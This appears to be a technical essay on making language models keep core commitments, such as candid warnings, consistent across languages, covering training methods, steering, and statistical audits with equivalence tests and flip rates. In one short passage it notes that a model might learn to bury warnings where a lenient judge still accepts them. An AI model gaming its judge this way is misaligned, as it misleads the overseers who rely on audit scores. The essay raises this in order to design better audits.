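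An instruction to reason in a particular language controls the model's visible reasoning, but the internal computation that produces it may use features common to many languages. Li and colleagues compared pairs of runs that had the same dilemma but different reasoning languages. The verdict changed in 19% of all pairs, and in 3% of the quarter whose written outputs were most alike. The content of the reasoning therefore seems to matter, but it may not explain every change. The instruction may have had other effects, since it also told the model to act as a native speaker, and the Chinese reasoning was only about a quarter as long.

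Two replies can also give the same verdict for different reasons, so *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026) measures agreement in answers separately from agreement in visible reasoning.

Having every model reason in English could remove some differences, but it would also apply whatever habits the model has learned from English text to everyone, and many users couldn't read the reasoning. Reasoning in the user's language, however, isn't always possible. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), models told to reason in Bengali or Yoruba complied less than a fifth of the time.

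### Translated examples

The cheapest way to train a model in several languages is to translate English requests and good replies to them. Han and colleagues translated 6,000 such pairs into six languages and trained a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters on them. Its accuracy on general academic questions rose by 0.9 percentage points, but it got worse at questions about everyday local culture. A stronger method trained the model to prefer English replies for English questions and translated replies for translated questions. It raised general accuracy by 1.9 points and lowered accuracy on local culture by 3.4.

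Part of that loss may be harmless, because the local questions named no country and a model had to guess it from the language. But the trained models also chose American or British answers more often when the question was in another language, and those are even less likely to suit the user.

Developers can avoid some of this by sorting examples before they translate them. Hashmat, Naseem and Raza (2026), in *Pak3H*, did this to build an Urdu test from three English datasets, and the same procedure would suit training data. Native speakers sorted 17,846 items. They judged that 85% could be translated directly and that 13% needed adapting, for instance by replacing American driving rules with Pakistani ones. They judged the other 2% so tied to a Western setting that adapting them might destroy their meaning. The sorters agreed least about a set of questions on common misconceptions. One was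 about what currency a traveller to France and Denmark will need. Some sorters considered it a general question about money, and others considered it a question about Western travel.

Training examples can be translated correctly and still reflect the judgements of people from another country. In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) trained three Japanese models on short moral judgements written by people in Japan or by people in the United States, Canada and Britain. Each set came in its original language and in translation. The table shows how well the models then predicted new judgements from Japan.

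| Training judgements | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese, in Japanese | 78% | 76% | 78% |
| Japanese, translated into English | 68% | 70% | 76% |
| Western, translated into Japanese | 49% | 63% | 76% |
| Western, in English | 53% | 67% | 71% |

For two of the models, the source of the judgements clearly mattered more than their language. The two sets of judgements came from different crowdsourcing sites, which may explain part of the gap. Predicting local judgements also isn't always a good aim. In the Japanese set, the statement "I'm addicted to gambling" counts as morally wrong, but a user who writes this to a model probably needs help more than a moral judgement.

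### Preferences from native speakers

A developer can ask native speakers which replies they prefer instead of translating English preferences. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Native speakers rated nine models' replies from 1 to 10 for cultural appropriateness. The researchers then paired the best and worst replies to each question and trained smaller models to make the better reply more likely and the worse one less likely.

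Training on native preferences raised a small Llama model's average score on questions about Chinese culture from 3.8 to 4.9. Native preferences mostly worked better than translated general-purpose ones, even when the translated sets were 3 to 17 times larger. But models that began with little knowledge of a culture gained little. Mistral 7B scored 2.34 on Japanese questions before training and 2.35 after it. A version of the Llama model with extra training on Japanese text scored 5.7 on those questions, compared with 2.6 for the original, and native preferences added only 0.3 more. Preferences can help a model choose among things it has already learned, but they are a poor substitute for training on text in the language.

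Only nine people supplied the main ratings, so the data can't represent three cultures. "Appropriate" also covers both how a reply is phrased and what it says. A rater who finds criticism rude might prefer the reply that leaves it out, and the model would learn to be less honest in that rater's language. To prevent this, a developer can offer raters two replies that differ only in how they say the lunch business loses money, so that the ratings affect the tone of the warning without removing it.

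### Consistency training

Consistency training uses parallel prompts and rewards a model for giving matching answers. In the method that Liu and colleagues developed, one part of the objective pulls the answers in two languages together, and another keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If both languages have equal weight and the translation is perfect, the ideal result for an answer y is

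P_new(y) ∝ P_a(y) × P_b(y)

where P_a and P_b are its original probabilities in languages a and b.

Suppose a factual question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one 90% of the time in English and 40% of the time in Swahili. Multiplying the probabilities for each answer gives 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for the right one and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for the wrong one. After training, the model is right 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or 86%, of the time in both languages. The more confident language has more influence, which usually helps because models tend to be less certain when they are wrong.

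English gets slightly worse in this example, and the same thing happened in practice. With equal weights, accuracy rose by 2.3 points in Swahili and fell by 4.8 in English. When Liu and colleagues adjusted the weights so that English changed less, accuracy rose by 4.2 points in Swahili and did not fall in English.

The same arithmetic can do harm when the right answer depends on the place. Suppose that in English the model gives the emergency number as "911" 95% of the time and "112" 5% of the time. In Spanish, it says "911" 40% of the time and "112" 60%. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.38 for "911" and 0.03 for "112", so after training the model would say "911" about 93% of the time in Spanish too. A user in Madrid, who needs "112", would get the wrong number more often than before. Liu and colleagues warn that strict consistency risks erasing legitimate differences of this kind.

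On general-knowledge questions in 12 languages, the method raised one 14-billion-parameter model's consistency score from 68.6 to 79.2 and its accuracy outside English by 9.6 points. Training on just 390 questions about microeconomics also improved consistency in anatomy and mathematics by about 11 points. This is encouraging for developers who can't write parallel prompts on every subject. But nearly all these tests were multiple-choice, so it is unknown whether the gains would extend to frank advice about someone's business.

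*Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a method that needs no parallel data labelled by people. It trains the answers in each language towards either the English answers or an aggregate of the answers in all languages. The method requires answers that a program can compare directly, such as numbers. An aggregate can also spread errors. Liu and colleagues found that an older method that used a majority vote across languages helped less than theirs, and they suspect that near-random answers in weaker languages corrupted the vote. If state media had slanted the answers in several languages, the vote could spread that slant too.

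### Steering internal activations

*Steering* changes a model's behaviour while it is replying, without retraining it. As a model processes text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers average the activations for each of two contrasting kinds of text, then subtract the second average from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activations pushes it towards the first kind of text.

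Han and colleagues found one direction that moved their model towards English and another that moved it towards local answers. The English direction, which helped with general knowledge, worked best around layer 20 of 48, and the local direction worked best around layer 28. Applying each at its own layer improved both general and local accuracy, although the models with the strongest alignment training never fully recovered their local knowledge. This suggests developers may be able to adjust shared and local behaviour separately, at least for facts.

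*Same Values, Different Languages?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) applied steering to values. The researchers wrote 14,400 dilemmas in Chinese and translated them into English, Japanese, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, for a total of 86,400. Each dilemma offers one action that upholds a "Chinese social value", such as harmony, patriotism or the rule of law, and one that conflicts with it. For each of 12 values, the researchers calculated the average difference in activations between the two kinds of action. They added this difference to the model's activations only in the layers where it was largest, and only when the text already seemed relevant to the value.

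Steering made Qwen3-8B more likely to choose the action that upheld the value in all four languages for which the researchers give detailed results.

| Language | Before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese | 62.6% | 68.2% |
| English | 62.7% | 70.0% |
| Japanese | 61.7% | 71.0% |
| Russian | 62.2% | 70.1% |

Directions calculated from Chinese text also worked in the other five languages. The largest drop in accuracy on three sets of general-knowledge questions was less than half a point. The choice of layers mattered, because steering all of them made the model support the values less and produce much more repetitive text.

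A developer could use the same technique to strengthen a core commitment, such as candour, in languages where it is weak. But the experiment shows less about Chinese values than the paper's title suggests. The conflicting action usually puts short-term or personal gain first, so a model may choose the other one because it is less selfish, which people in most cultures would approve of. The 12 values are also the ones the Chinese government promotes as "core socialist values", and the scenarios came from reports in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Steering a model towards them in Spanish or Arabic would apply one government's list to speakers of those languages rather than adapt the model to them.

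### Building cultural cues into the model

Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CALM*, add new components to a model so that it processes cultural cues separately from the task. CALM stands for "Culturally Self-Aware Language Models", though the "self-awareness" is a calculation and not a claim about experience. The system works in four steps:

1. It separates what the user wants done from explicit cultural signs, such as idioms and honorifics, and from subtler ones, such as tone and indirectness.
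2. It groups similar cultural signs together and relates the explicit ones to the subtle ones.
3. It sends the result through specialised components that deal with context, relationships and social norms, and combines their outputs into a cultural profile.
4. It drafts an answer, estimates which cultural profile the draft fits, and revises the draft if the two profiles differ too much.

CALM, which is built on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, separates the task from the culture, much like the division between substance and manner. It scored 89.1 out of 100 at telling true statements about cultures from false ones, compared with 93.1 for GPT-4. It scored 88.6 for the cultures with the least data. But it was more accurate than GPT-4 (84% against 78%) at predicting whether people in five English-speaking countries would consider a post hateful.

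These tests measure cultural knowledge and classification. They don't show whether CALM would give a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker the same warning about a failing business. Its last step could even make that less likely, since the system might revise a reply whose frankness didn't fit the profile.

### An objective with three terms

A developer can combine these methods by training the model to reduce a total like this:

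Loss = L_task + λ × L_core + μ × L_local

L_task is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the model's replies in each language improve. The weights λ and μ set how much the other two terms count.

L_core penalises differences between languages, but only in properties on the developer's core list. For each core property φ, it takes the gap in probability from the definition of invariance and counts only the part beyond the margin δ:

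max(0, |P(φ | T_a(x)) − P(φ | T_b(x))| − δ)

L_core is the average of these penalties. A model can be consistent across languages and still be wrong, so L_task also needs examples that express the core values correctly in every language.

L_local trains the model to match native speakers' preferences between two replies that are both consistent with the core values. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model favours the reply the speakers chose. The loss is small when p is close to 1 and large when p is close to 0.

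The letter to the great-uncle in Lucknow shows why L_core must not cover everything. Suppose that before training, the model's drafts have these properties:

| Property | In English | In Hindi | Gap beyond a margin of 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells him he is no longer safe to drive | 95% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Asks after his health first | 20% | 90% | 0.65 |

If the developer penalised both gaps, the greeting would contribute more than three times as much to the loss as the missing warning. Training could reduce the loss most by removing the greeting from Hindi letters, adding it to English ones, or doing some of both. If 55% of the letters in each language had the greeting, almost half the Hindi letters would lack a courtesy the great-uncle expects, and more than half the English ones would have a greeting that might seem odd. If only the warning is on the core list, training pushes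 the model to add the missing warning, and L_local can keep the greeting in Hindi.

The hardest part in practice is estimating P(φ). The developer needs a judge, usually another model, that can recognise a clear warning in every language. If the judge accepts a warning buried in the last line, the model may learn to put warnings there. People who read each language therefore need to check the judge, and the developer needs to test the finished model separately.

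### What can still go wrong

Even with this objective, a model may apply English judgements everywhere. English usually supplies the most examples and the most confident answers, so training that brings languages together tends to move the other languages' answers toward the English ones. A test that measures only consistency would count this as a success. Ramezani and Xu found that models tend to reject harmless customs and to accept behaviour that local people consider rude if it looks right by English-speaking standards. Speakers of several languages should therefore help to write the examples for the core, and English should be the reference only where its answers are demonstrably better.

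The preference term can produce stereotypes. Shen and colleagues illustrate their system with a user in Varanasi who is uncomfortable when an assistant recommends beef. This is a reasonable guess about a Hindu holy city, but many Muslims live there too. A developer can teach a model to follow what users say instead of an average by including pairs of training prompts in the same language with different cues. For example, one Hindi speaker asks for gentle feedback and another wants only the problems. The good replies to them differ but contain the same facts.

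Gains may also go mainly to languages that already have plenty of data. Liu and colleagues left Swahili and Yoruba out of their 12-language experiment because most of the models did no better than chance in them. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training only in English made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model much less likely to reply in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian.

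Smaller languages can benefit from safety training without examples of their own. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) used a method in which a model learns from its own outputs, with training in four languages and testing in ten. The method protected users better than rival methods, which remained inadequate in Swahili and Javanese.

Because L_core averages the gaps between English and the other languages, it can be low even when one language has a large gap. If the model matches its English behaviour perfectly in 19 languages but names the fatal flaw 40 percentage points less often in a twentieth, the average gap is only 2 points. Penalising the largest gap instead would focus training on the twentieth language.

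## How to audit the division

An auditor of the finished model checks that it keeps each commitment in the fixed core equally well in every language. The auditor also checks that the variation in the local layer suits the people who receive it.

### Six steps

An audit of a core commitment can go in this order:

1. Choose a commitment from the specification and turn it into a property that any reply either has or lacks, such as "says plainly that the business loses money on every lunch". Before seeing any replies, set the largest acceptable gap between languages and the lowest acceptable rate.
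2. Write a set of parallel prompts that vary the business, the sums and the wording.
3. Ask native speakers to check that the versions mean the same and sound equally formal and urgent.
4. Collect many replies in each language from the version of the model that ordinary users get, including its standing instructions.
5. Score each reply for the property.
6. Compare the languages, allowing for how much the results vary within one language.

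The auditor should write some of the prompts in Hindi first and translate them into English, since models may do better in the language a prompt was originally written in. Farid and colleagues tested for this with moral questions from English sources, from a Chinese source and from speakers of each of six languages. The models agreed with people most in English on the questions from English sources and on those from the speakers. On the Chinese questions they did slightly better in Russian than in English or Chinese, so the source language can't explain the whole English advantage.

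### A baseline within one language

If a model names the flaw in 95% of its English replies in the long run, two batches of 400 English replies will differ by more than 2.5 percentage points about one time in ten by chance. So if a Hindi batch differs from an English one by 2 points, the auditor has no reason yet to blame the language. The auditor can get a baseline for this noise by sampling English twice and comparing the batches as if they were two languages.

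Rewording a prompt also adds variation. In *Lost in Translation*, Kumar (2026) measured how strongly ten open models preferred stereotyped sentences to counter-stereotyped ones, on a scale where 0.5 means no preference. Kumar translated 362 English test items into seven languages, and also reworded the English originals by translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back. Rewording alone typically changed a model's average by 0.008. The Spanish average was 0.007 below the English one, no more than rewording produces, but the Hindi average was 0.030 below.

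Kumar then added artificial shifts of known size to the reworded English scores to see whether the procedure would detect them. It detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Someone auditing business advice could do the same by secretly deleting the warning from some replies and checking whether the Hindi score falls. This test also protects against software mistakes. When Kumar put back two common labelling errors, all the reliable differences between languages disappeared, and the program gave no sign that anything was wrong.

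### Measurement invariance

Survey researchers have a similar problem when they compare countries. Suppose a survey asks whether most people can be trusted. If people in one country think of their neighbours and people in another think of strangers, two equally trusting people may give different answers. A survey has *measurement invariance* if people with the same attitude are equally likely to give each answer, whichever group they belong to. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed specifically for AI, calls this a necessary condition for valid comparisons between populations.

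Measurement invariance is a property of the test, not the model. If a test lacks it, a model that behaves the same way in Hindi and English can get different scores, and a model that behaves differently in the two languages can get the same score.

Researchers disagree about how strictly to require that a test measure the same thing across groups. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, one widely used index of human values fails the strict standard across countries, and the index's creator, Christian Welzel, rejects that standard. The problem is worse for broad traits. In *Large language model psychometrics*, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask whether a construct such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a person.

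An auditor can avoid much of this dispute by testing commitments that are visible in a reply, rather than inferring hidden traits. For example, a scorer can check whether the reply says that the business loses money. The prompts must still mean the same thing in each language, and the scorers must apply the same standard.

### Translations that change the question

Even a good translation can make one question harder and leave the next unchanged. Psychometricians call this *differential item functioning*, which means that an item is easier or harder for one group after allowing for the group's overall performance. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for it in translated questions that more than 100 models had answered. They ranked the mathematics questions by difficulty in each of 11 languages. The correlation between rankings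 was 0.72 for German and Russian but only 0.19 for French and Telugu. Some questions kept almost the same rank in every language, while others moved nearly from one end of the ranking to the other.

If a model misses the flaw in Hindi on only three of 40 prompts, the auditor should reread those three translations first. But the auditor shouldn't drop a prompt just because the languages differ on it. The model may really be failing there, and removing every such prompt would guarantee that the audit finds no differences between languages.

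Translation errors are common, but they don't always explain the differences. Kumar had Claude Opus 5.5 check 2,497 machine translations, and it rated 69% as fully preserving the contrast between the two sentences. The rate was lowest in Korean, at 55%, mostly because the two sentences used different levels of politeness. In other cases, the name Ebony was translated as the word for the wood. Yet the drop below English, beyond what rewording produced, was almost as large on the faithful translations (0.018) as on all of them (0.020).

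It also helps to repeat part of the audit with a second translator. Li and colleagues did this for their moral dilemmas and found a similar pattern with Google Translate, so their reasoning-language effect is unlikely to come from the way one translator renders the text. The translators could still share a fault that only a native speaker would notice.

### Judges that score languages differently

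Few auditors can pay people to read every reply, so they usually have another model do the scoring. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave model judges the same professionally translated replies in 23 languages. On a scale from 1 to 5, average scores differed by about half a point between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages, with Hindi and Hebrew at the top and French, Spanish and Italian near the bottom. Judges were generally more lenient in languages with less training data, where models tend to perform worse, so this leniency can hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

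Developers usually validate a judge by showing it pairs of replies and counting how often it ranks the better one higher. This test can miss the problem, because a judge can rank every pair correctly and still score everything in one language too high. One judge in the study ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same pass mark for both languages, it accepted 23% of the English replies and 67% of the Ukrainian ones.

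Suppose a judge recognises every clear warning about the lunch business, but also accepts 10% of the vague English replies and 40% of the vague Hindi ones. If 90% of the English replies and 80% of the Hindi replies really contain a clear warning, the judge will report:

English: 90% + 0.10 × 10% = 91%

Hindi: 80% + 0.40 × 20% = 88%

The real gap is 10 points, but the audit shows 3. To correct for this, the auditor needs native speakers to score a random sample of the replies in each language, so that the judge's error rates in that language can be estimated. Copying a prompt that worked for someone else isn't enough. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) compared four judges in 27 languages and found that the same way of prompting can affect judges differently.

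### Answer formats

Many studies of models' values use survey questions because fixed answers are easy to score. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested how much the question's format affects the answers. They gave 180 opinion questions to five leading models of the time, changing only whether the options ran from most to least or the reverse, and whether the model answered with a number or in words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A researcher who used different formats in two languages could easily mistake a format effect for a cultural difference.

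Earlier research found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. Khan and colleagues found similar preferences when they gave the model a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. The forced choices are therefore poor evidence that GPT-4o would treat people unequally when advising a hospital, though the neutral answers don't prove that it would treat them equally.

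Open questions have their own problems, but they are closer to how people use AI systems. Samway and colleagues collected both ratings and written answers about restrictions on human rights, and how well the two agreed depended on the model and the language. In their small comparison with people, no model's ratings differed significantly from the people's, but the written answers of nine of the 11 models did. An auditor who wants to test a system's advice should therefore ask it for advice. If the auditor also uses rating scales, the result should hold when the options are reversed.

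### Showing that two languages are close enough

A significance test on the scored replies can miss a real difference if the researcher collected too little data. A non-significant result means that the data would not be surprising if there were no difference. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains why it is a mistake to conclude from such a result, as many researchers do, that there is no difference.

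A developer could get a result of "no significant difference" between languages by keeping the audit small, because smaller samples are less likely to reveal a real gap. Suppose a model names the flaw in 38 of 40 English replies (95%) and 36 of 40 Hindi replies (90%). The difference isn't significant, but the true gap could easily be more than 10 points.

An *equivalence test* puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the languages are alike. The auditor starts by assuming that the gap is at least as large as the agreed margin, and needs enough evidence to reject that assumption in both directions. In practice, the 90% confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely inside the margin.

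Now suppose the auditor collects 400 replies in each language, the rates are again 95% and 90%, and the margin is 5 points. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 400 + 0.90 × 0.10 / 400) ≈ 0.0185

The interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or about 3 points, either side of the observed gap, so it runs from about 2 to 8 points. Much of it is above 5, so the auditor can't say that the two languages are equivalent. The auditor also hasn't shown that the true gap exceeds 5, because some of the interval is below 5.

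The table shows how the conclusion depends on the rates and the number of replies.

| Replies per language | English | Hindi | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within 5 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 95% | 90% | −5 to 15 | No | Not shown |
| 400 | 95% | 90% | 2 to 8 | Yes | Not shown |
| 400 | 95% | 93% | −1 to 4.8 | No | Yes |
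| 4,000 | 95% | 93% | 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes |

The model in the last row behaves slightly differently in Hindi, but by less than the margin, so it passes. Whether it should pass depends on the margin, and choosing the margin is a judgement about harm. A gap of 5 points means that 500 more people in every 10,000 miss the warning. That may be too many if their savings are at stake, and far too many if the model is failing to respond to people who are suicidal. Narrower margins require more replies. If both true rates were 95%, an auditor would need about 330 replies per language for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, and about 8,100 within 1 point.

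These calculations assume that the replies are independent, which they aren't if the auditor asks the same 20 questions 20 times each. If replies to the same question have a correlation of only 0.1, the interval in the main example widens to roughly 0 to 10. Asking 400 different questions once each is usually better. Comparing each prompt with its translation also helps, because it removes some of the variation between easy and hard prompts.

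The auditor should also test whether the model meets the minimum rate. With 360 successes in 400 Hindi replies, the long-run rate could plausibly be as low as about 87.5%, so the results don't establish that the model meets a 90% minimum. For some commitments, a one-sided test is enough. It is acceptable for a model to refuse to help with bomb-making slightly more often in Hindi than in English, so the auditor needs to rule out only a lower rate. Lakens's textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls this a test for non-inferiority.

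In an audit of 20 languages, even a model that behaved identically in all of them would probably fail at least one of the 19 comparisons with English by chance, at 400 replies each. The auditor should therefore collect more replies and use new prompts to retest any language that narrowly fails, but should not keep retesting until it passes.

### Flip rate

A model can have the same average in two languages and still treat individual requests quite differently. The *flip rate* is the share of matched requests on which the verdict changes when the language does. If a model condemns 50 people in English and a different 50 in Chinese, the averages match but 100 verdicts have flipped. Li and colleagues varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately, and found that each model's highest flip rate was between 16% and 37%.

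Flip rates also need a baseline, which is how often two replies in the same language disagree. Suppose every English reply has a 95% chance of naming the flaw and every Hindi reply a 90% chance, whatever the prompt. An English reply and a Hindi reply to the same prompt will disagree 14% of the time, but two English replies will disagree 9.5% of the time and two Hindi replies 18%. The 14% alone would be no evidence that the model treats particular requests differently in the two languages. Li and colleagues avoided this noise by generating replies without random sampling, but rewording a dilemma within one language might still have flipped some of the verdicts.

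The judge can cause flips too. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four models choose the better of two answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of both. Switching from English changed between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices, although the correct choice was the same. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 14.2% of its choices when the language switched to Chinese, but it also changed 13.6% when the order of the answers was swapped in English. An auditor who used Claude Haiku 4.5 to compare replies and found a flip rate of 14% might learn nothing about the model under test.

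High flip rates can also reveal differences that a reassuring average hides. In Kumar's experiment, the lower stereotype scores outside English may mean that the models had different associations in those languages, rather than fewer. A model's score on an English item predicted its score on the translation only weakly (a correlation of 0.23, against 0.48 for reworded English), and the models' preferences were about as strong as in English.

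### Auditing the local layer

Native speakers should judge whether a reply's manner is fitting, and a separate check should establish whether its substance is the same across languages. The auditor shouldn't test whether manner is the same, since it isn't a fault for a Hindi letter to ask after a great-uncle's health more often than an English one.

The raters should come from several places where people use the language, and should include people its conventions may slight. Suppose 100 Hindi speakers rate the pronoun a model uses for a cleaner, and 77 of the 90 office workers approve but only 3 of the 10 domestic workers do. Overall approval is 80%, which hides the objections of the people the pronoun affects. The auditor should report the groups separately and recruit enough domestic workers for a reliable figure.

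Readers can approve of a reply without understanding it, so a different group of readers should apply the same-belief test. If 90% of Hindi speakers find the reply about the lunch business courteous but only half realise that the business loses money, the reply fails. A reply that everyone understands but most find insulting needs a change of manner.

Translated prompts are also poor at revealing a model's local failures. Kumar's items came from English, so they can't show whether a model repeats the stereotypes that matter most in India. Hindi speakers need to write some of the tests, including some with no English counterpart. The auditor can score those against local standards but can't use them to measure a gap between languages.

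### Monitoring after release

An audit covers only one version of the model and the prompts someone thought to write, but users ask about other things, and developers change the model and its instructions. To flag unexpected shifts, Anthropic suggests comparing a model's *value profile* (its average position on axes such as warmth against rigour) before and after release. This could reveal, for example, that an update had made Claude much warmer in Hindi but not in other languages.

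With 5,000 conversations before the update and 5,000 after it, chance would rarely move the average by more than 0.04 standard deviations. A change slightly above that could be statistically significant but too small for any user to notice, so the developer needs to decide in advance how large a shift to investigate.

The shift may also come from the users. Hindi speakers might start asking about exams instead of business plans, so the developer has to control for such changes, as Anthropic did. A profile can also stay the same while the model starts omitting a crucial warning, because the profile averages over thousands of conversations in which no such warning was needed. Monitoring works best as a signal to rerun the parallel prompts. The developer should also rerun the most important ones after every update, whether or not the profile changes.

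### What to publish and what outsiders need

Khan and colleagues recommend that researchers register their plans before testing, so that they can't choose the most flattering result afterwards. A developer could do this by publishing the property, the margin, the minimum rate and the number of replies before the audit begins. Khan and colleagues also recommend red-teaming, in which other people try to overturn the finding by changing the method.

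The audit report should give the model version, its standing instructions, the dates and the raw counts for every language, with confidence intervals. Pooled figures, like those in Anthropic's system card, can hide a bad result in one language. The report should also give the baseline within one language, the judge's error rates in each language, and the number of refusals and unreadable replies and how the auditor counted them. If the auditor removed any prompts, the report should list them and give the result with them included.

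The developer should publish enough prompts and translations for native speakers to criticise, but an independent body should keep the rest secret so that the developer can't train the model to pass them.

An outside auditor needs access to the same system that users get, since a version with different instructions may behave differently. The auditor also needs the specification, including its examples, to know which differences the developer allows. Testing 20 commitments in 20 languages, with 400 replies for each commitment in each language, would produce 160,000 replies. A model can score that many quickly, but native speakers would have to read 8,000 replies to check even 5% of them. Someone other than the developer should choose these readers.

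Finally, the auditor needs the right to publish a failure without the developer's approval and the right to be told when the model changes. If the auditor isn't told, a company could pass an audit in March and replace the model in April, and Hindi speakers would have no way to know that the published results no longer apply to the advice they get.
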